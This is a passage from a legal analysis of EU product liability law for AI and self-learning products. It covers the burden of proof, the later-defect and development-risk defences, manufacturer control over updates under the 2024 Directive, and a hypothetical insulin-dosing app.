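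The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. In *Product Liability Directive*, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties called the reform a lost opportunity and criticised it for not reversing the burden of proof. The legislators deliberately avoided a reversal, which would have required manufacturers to prove their products safe whenever someone made a claim. A reversal might make only a modest difference in many AI cases, because a claimant with a plausible case and the company's own logs can often meet the "likely" standard. The difference is larger for claimants who cannot afford an expert to read the logs, or whose evidence a third party such as a cloud provider holds, since the Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law.

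Disclosure also cannot produce an explanation that the manufacturer does not have. Its engineers may know that the car failed to detect the lorry but not why. The presumptions matter most here, because they let the passenger win without that explanation. Driving into a lorry in daylight looks like an obvious malfunction, and a collision is the typical result of failing to detect an obstacle.

The manufacturer would then try to rebut the presumption with its fleet statistics, four accidents against ten. Article 10 does not set a standard for deciding whether those figures show that the car was safe enough. The patient whose tumour the diagnostic program missed faces this problem earlier. The European Law Institute points out that the presumption for obvious malfunctions requires some idea of what the product should never do, and a program that everyone knows will miss some tumours has not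 obviously malfunctioned when it misses one. To show that a defect is likely, the patient must first persuade the court that the program's error rate is too high.

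## Who is liable for defects that appear or become discoverable after sale?

The 1985 Directive gives producers two easily confused defences that depend on when a defect arose or could be discovered. The later-defect defence in Article 7(b) covers defects that arose after the product was put into circulation, while the development-risk defence in Article 7(e) covers defects that already existed but could not be discovered at that time.

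Suppose the brake cable on a bicycle snaps. If a repair shop damaged the cable a year after the sale, the manufacturer can rely on Article 7(b), which only requires it to show that the defect probably arose later. If the manufacturer made the cable from a new alloy that turns brittle in sea air, the defect existed from the start, however late the cable broke. The manufacturer can then rely only on Article 7(e), which is harder to use because it requires proof that science could not have revealed the problem.

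The later-defect defence is based on the producer's control over the product. The Polish government explains that producers are liable because they expose other people to a danger, and are not liable for a danger that arose when they no longer had any influence over the product. A bicycle manufacturer loses that influence at the sale, while a company that can still change its product over the internet keeps it.

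### Learning and updates under the old rules

*A broken notion*, a paper on product liability and modern technology, considers whether producers should still be able to plead that a defect arose later when technology lets them control a product after it leaves the factory. On a literal reading, Article 7(b) gives them that defence. If a robot mower learns to cut across a sandpit, for example, the producer can say that it did not do so when it left the factory. The result is even odder with a faulty update, because the manufacturer creates the danger itself and can then argue that the danger is new.

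The counter-argument is that a product whose design allows dangerous learning was defective from the start. The mower resembles the brittle cable because, although the harm came later, it never had a fixed limit to keep it out of the sandpit. The Polish government accepts this reasoning in its explanation of the new rules, stating that a producer cannot rely on the late appearance of a danger if the product's own features made it prone to that kind of change.

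This works well for the mower, because engineers know how to set such limits, but it works badly for updates. An error that programmers make two years after the sale was not a feature of the product when it was sold, and treating the mere ability to receive updates as a defect would make almost every connected device defective. It is also less convincing where no known design would have prevented the harmful learning. Even if a claimant defeats the Article 7(b) defence by proving that the defect existed from the start, the producer can still argue under Article 7(e) that nobody could have found it.

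### What "undiscoverable" means

Izquierdo Grau, in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, traces the development-risk defence to thalidomide, a drug that went on sale in Germany in 1957 and caused malformations in about 4,000 babies there. A 1976 proposal for the Directive made producers liable even for defects that nobody could have detected. The European Parliament asked for an exemption for such defects in 1979, but the member states disagreed about it. The 1985 compromise gave producers the defence but allowed each state to exclude it.

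The Court of Justice interpreted the defence in *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95, 1997). Under the British statute, the defence depended on whether a producer of similar products might have been expected to discover the defect. The Commission objected that this compared a company with its competitors, as a negligence test would. The Court dismissed the case because the Commission had not shown that British courts would apply the statute contrary to the Directive. However, it read Article 7(e) strictly. The producer must prove that the objective state of knowledge, including its most advanced level, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The producer's own knowledge and the usual practice in its industry are irrelevant.

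The Court counted only knowledge that was accessible when the product went into circulation. Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the Court, thought it unreasonable, for example, to expect a European producer to know of a study by a researcher in Manchuria published in Chinese in a local journal. Izquierdo Grau points out that machine translation and AI have since made such research much easier to find, so companies will struggle to plead ignorance.

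For a self-learning product, the development risks defence depends largely on how specifically the court describes the defect. Developers know that a learning system can pick up dangerous behaviour, but nobody may be able to predict which behaviour. The English High Court faced a similar problem in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions when doctors knew that some blood carried the virus but could not identify the infected bags. The court rejected the defence because the risk was known.

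Izquierdo Grau similarly argues that unpredictability is an inherent risk of any product with AI, and therefore not an unknown one. But almost any risk is known if it is described generally enough. Pharmacologists know that a new drug may have side effects they have not thought of. If that were enough to defeat the defence, it would never apply to medicines either. The known risk in the blood case was a specific virus, which is much narrower than the risk that "the system might learn something harmful".

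### Manufacturer's control in the 2024 Directive

Article 11 of the European Union's 2024 Directive keeps both defences but greatly restricts the later-defect defence for digital products. A company cannot use it if the defect is due to one of the following, provided that it is within the manufacturer's control:

- a related service;
- software, including updates and upgrades;
- a lack of updates or upgrades necessary to maintain safety;
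- a substantial modification of the product.

A manufacturer has control over a component or modification if it makes or supplies it, or agrees to someone else doing so. It also has control if it can supply updates, even if it never does. Recital 50 expressly includes defects that result from machine-learning algorithms. It gives the example of a smart television whose manufacturer presents a video app as part of the set, although the buyer must download the app from another company's website. If the app is defective, the television manufacturer is liable alongside the app's developer, even though the defect arose after the sale.

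According to recital 51, the Directive imposes no duty to provide updates, despite its rule on missing ones. The law firm Freshfields nevertheless sees a de facto obligation to keep AI products up to current safety standards. Both statements are correct in a sense, because a customer cannot use the Directive to demand an update, but the company is liable if the lack of a necessary update causes an injury. The recital is mainly about updates that protect against hackers, whereas Article 11 covers any update necessary for safety, which would include a correction to a program that has learned badly.

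The wording also gives companies an incentive to stop supporting old products. A company that dismantles its update system can no longer supply updates, so it may lose control of the product and no longer be liable for failing to provide updates that become necessary later. It remains liable for defects that existed when it lost control. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will reduce this incentive by requiring security support for many connected products, generally for at least five years, but it does not apply to cars or medical devices.

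A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes liable as a manufacturer. It can avoid liability by proving that the defect is in a part that its modification did not affect. A modification is substantial if product safety rules treat it as such. Where those rules set no threshold, the modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and it must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk.

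Under recital 40, an AI system's continuous learning can itself be a substantial modification. The product then counts as newly supplied on the day of the change, and the ten-year limit on claims starts again. (The limit is now 25 years for personal injuries that are slow to emerge.) Oddly, a manufacturer that foresaw the change in its risk assessment has not substantially modified the product, so the original ten years continue to run. A less thorough manufacturer may face a new period.

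Izquierdo Grau argues in his 2026 article that a fixed ten-year limit does not suit products that keep learning. He would start the period when the product leaves the manufacturer's control. The aim is reasonable, but Article 17 expressly starts the period when the product reaches the market. The legislators also declined to adopt a European Law Institute proposal that would have lifted the limit for some damage caused by machine learning. He concedes that ten years may be long enough in practice, because technology becomes obsolete quickly.

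The restrictions in Article 11(2) apply only to the later-defect defence, so the development-risk defence remains available for software, but with a later date for judging what science could reveal. Article 11(1)(e) refers to knowledge when the product reached the market "or" while the manufacturer had control, so a company might argue that it can choose the earlier date. But Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, and the Polish government also reads the provision as making the producer liable for every defect that anyone could have detected before its control ended. The defence covers only defects that could not have been discovered, so it does not help a company that knows about a dangerous behaviour but cannot train it out of the system.

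### One dosing app under both Directives

In this hypothetical example, a patient with diabetes uses a phone app that recommends insulin doses and adapts to her records.

- **March, first year:** The company supplies the app.
- **Spring and summer:** The patient often eats a late snack without recording it. The app attributes her high readings to a need for more insulin and gradually raises her evening dose.
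- **September:** The company sends out an update containing an error. The app now ignores some of the insulin still active from earlier doses.
- **February, second year:** Researchers publish a study showing that apps of this type drift towards overdoses when users leave out meals. The company could correct this with an update but does not.
- **June:** On an evening without a snack, the patient takes the recommended dose and loses consciousness.

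The result depends on which of these events caused the overdose and which Directive applies. The comparison assumes that a court would treat the app as a product under the 1985 Directive.

| Cause | 1985 Directive | 2024 Directive |
|---|---|---|
| The app's learning | The company can use the later-defect defence unless the app lacked safe limits from the start. If it did, the company can try the development-risk defence, based on knowledge in March of the first year. | The later-defect defence fails. The development-risk defence also fails, because the study appeared while the company still had control. |
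| The faulty update | The later-defect defence succeeds unless the court treats the update as a separate product, first supplied in September. | The later-defect defence fails. The development-risk defence is unrealistic, because ordinary testing would have revealed the error. |
| The missing update | No rule covers it. The patient must prove an original defect, or negligence under national law. | The later-defect defence fails if the update was necessary to maintain safety. |

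The study's date matters most for the app's learning. If the researchers had published it in August of the second year, after the accident, the company might still have a development-risk defence under the 2024 Directive. It would have to prove that the most advanced knowledge available before the accident could not have revealed the problem. That would be difficult if its own records already showed evening doses rising for thousands of users, since anyone analysing them could have noticed the rise.

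Now suppose that the company did issue a correction in April and the patient ignored it. Under recital 51, a manufacturer is not liable for a missing update if the owner fails to install it. Recital 55 instead lets a court reduce or exclude compensation if the injured person was negligent in not installing an update. The two recitals are consistent if recital 51 applies where the missing update is the only defect, for example when someone finds a new way to hack an otherwise sound app. The dosing app was already defective because of what it had learned, so the company would remain liable, possibly for a smaller sum.

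The result can also depend on who controls the learning. The company clearly has control if it collects data from all users, retrains the app on its own servers and sends out the new version. If the app learns separately on each phone, the company may never see what it has learned, but it still has control because it can send updates. The patient does not become responsible merely because her own records taught the app to overdose her. Her compensation could fall only if she was at fault, and the company should expect patients to forget to record a snack.

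The case is harder if a clinic retrains the app on its own patients' data without the company's consent. Under Article 8(2), the clinic becomes liable as a manufacturer if the retraining is a substantial modification made outside the company's control and the clinic then supplies the app to patients. But the company can still send updates to the app, which counts as control if the definition is read literally. On that reading, nobody could modify a connected product outside its manufacturer's control, and the rule would hardly ever apply to such products. A court would probably ask instead who controlled the particular change.

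Finally, the app might run on a device that never connects to the internet, so the company cannot send updates. The patient could argue that the learning software is still within the company's control because the company supplied it, and recital 50 gives some support for this. If the argument fails, she has to base her claim on the original design, as under the 1985 Directive.

### Should companies keep the development-risk defence?

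Supporters of the defence argue that companies cannot prevent or insure against a danger that nobody knows about. Insurers calculate premiums from the likely number and cost of accidents. They have no figures for an unknown defect, so they may refuse cover or charge for the worst case. The manufacturer may then abandon a product that would have helped far more people than it harmed. Software makes insurance harder in one respect, because a hidden defect affects every copy of a version and the claims may all arrive together. Izquierdo Grau reports that most participants in the Commission's consultation opposed abolishing the defence.

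But the injured patient could not foresee the defect either, and is less able to bear the cost. The loss-spreading argument for strict liability applies whether or not anyone could have discovered the defect. Germany has held drug manufacturers liable for development risks since 1976, and it still has a large pharmaceutical industry. This makes the most pessimistic predictions about innovation less plausible, though it does not prove that the liability is harmless to innovation.

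Izquierdo Grau would abolish the defence for AI or interpret it very narrowly. He argues that a self-driving car decides using data from its whole fleet, which makes its decisions more predictable. This argument is weak because a fleet can drive millions of kilometres without meeting the situation that exposes a blind spot, and the manufacturer does not learn where to look just by having more data. He also finds it hard to imagine a security weakness that nobody could have foreseen, particularly since the EU is to have a public database of vulnerabilities. But a database helps only with weaknesses that someone has already reported.

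His argument from control is stronger. The developer of a learning system can correct its data and decisions after sale, whereas a drug manufacturer cannot change a pill that a patient has swallowed. Izquierdo Grau adds in the 2026 article that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout the systems' life. He limits this analysis to "generative" AI, which confuses generating content with learning after release. A dosing app may keep learning after release without generating anything, and a system that generates text may stop learning before then.

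In the earlier article, Tereszkiewicz concluded from the Commission's 2022 proposal that a manufacturer could not use the development-risk defence at all while it had control. But the recital he relied on concerned the later-defect defence, and a developer that can correct a system may not know what needs correcting. The adopted text does not go as far as he concluded, because control only extends the period in which the defect must have been undiscoverable.

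He would keep the defence for medicines and food, where he thinks it strikes a fair balance between producers and victims. Yet he reports that Spain has excluded it for medicines and food, and France and Germany for blood and pharmaceutical products. Their governments evidently thought that users of these products deserve more protection from unknown dangers than users of other products.

The Commission's 2022 proposal would have ended such national exceptions, but the Council insisted on keeping them. Under Article 18 of the 2024 Directive, member states may maintain existing exceptions if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They may also introduce new ones for specific product categories, provided the exceptions serve the public interest and are proportionate. A state planning a new exception must notify the Commission and wait up to six months for a non-binding opinion. "All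 products with AI" might be too broad, since it would include both toys and surgical robots, but AI-based medical devices would be a plausible category. Izquierdo Grau warns that victims of the same AI product could then receive different treatment in different countries.

Poland proposes to keep the defence for all products. Its bill was published on 27 May 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Product regulation and compliance update series* (2026). The Polish government says that Polish law already has the defence, and does not discuss the option of excluding it. The bill would move the date for judging knowledge to the end of the manufacturer's control. A Polish user of the dosing app would therefore bear the loss if the company proved that nobody could have discovered the problem before the accident, unless she could claim under other rules.
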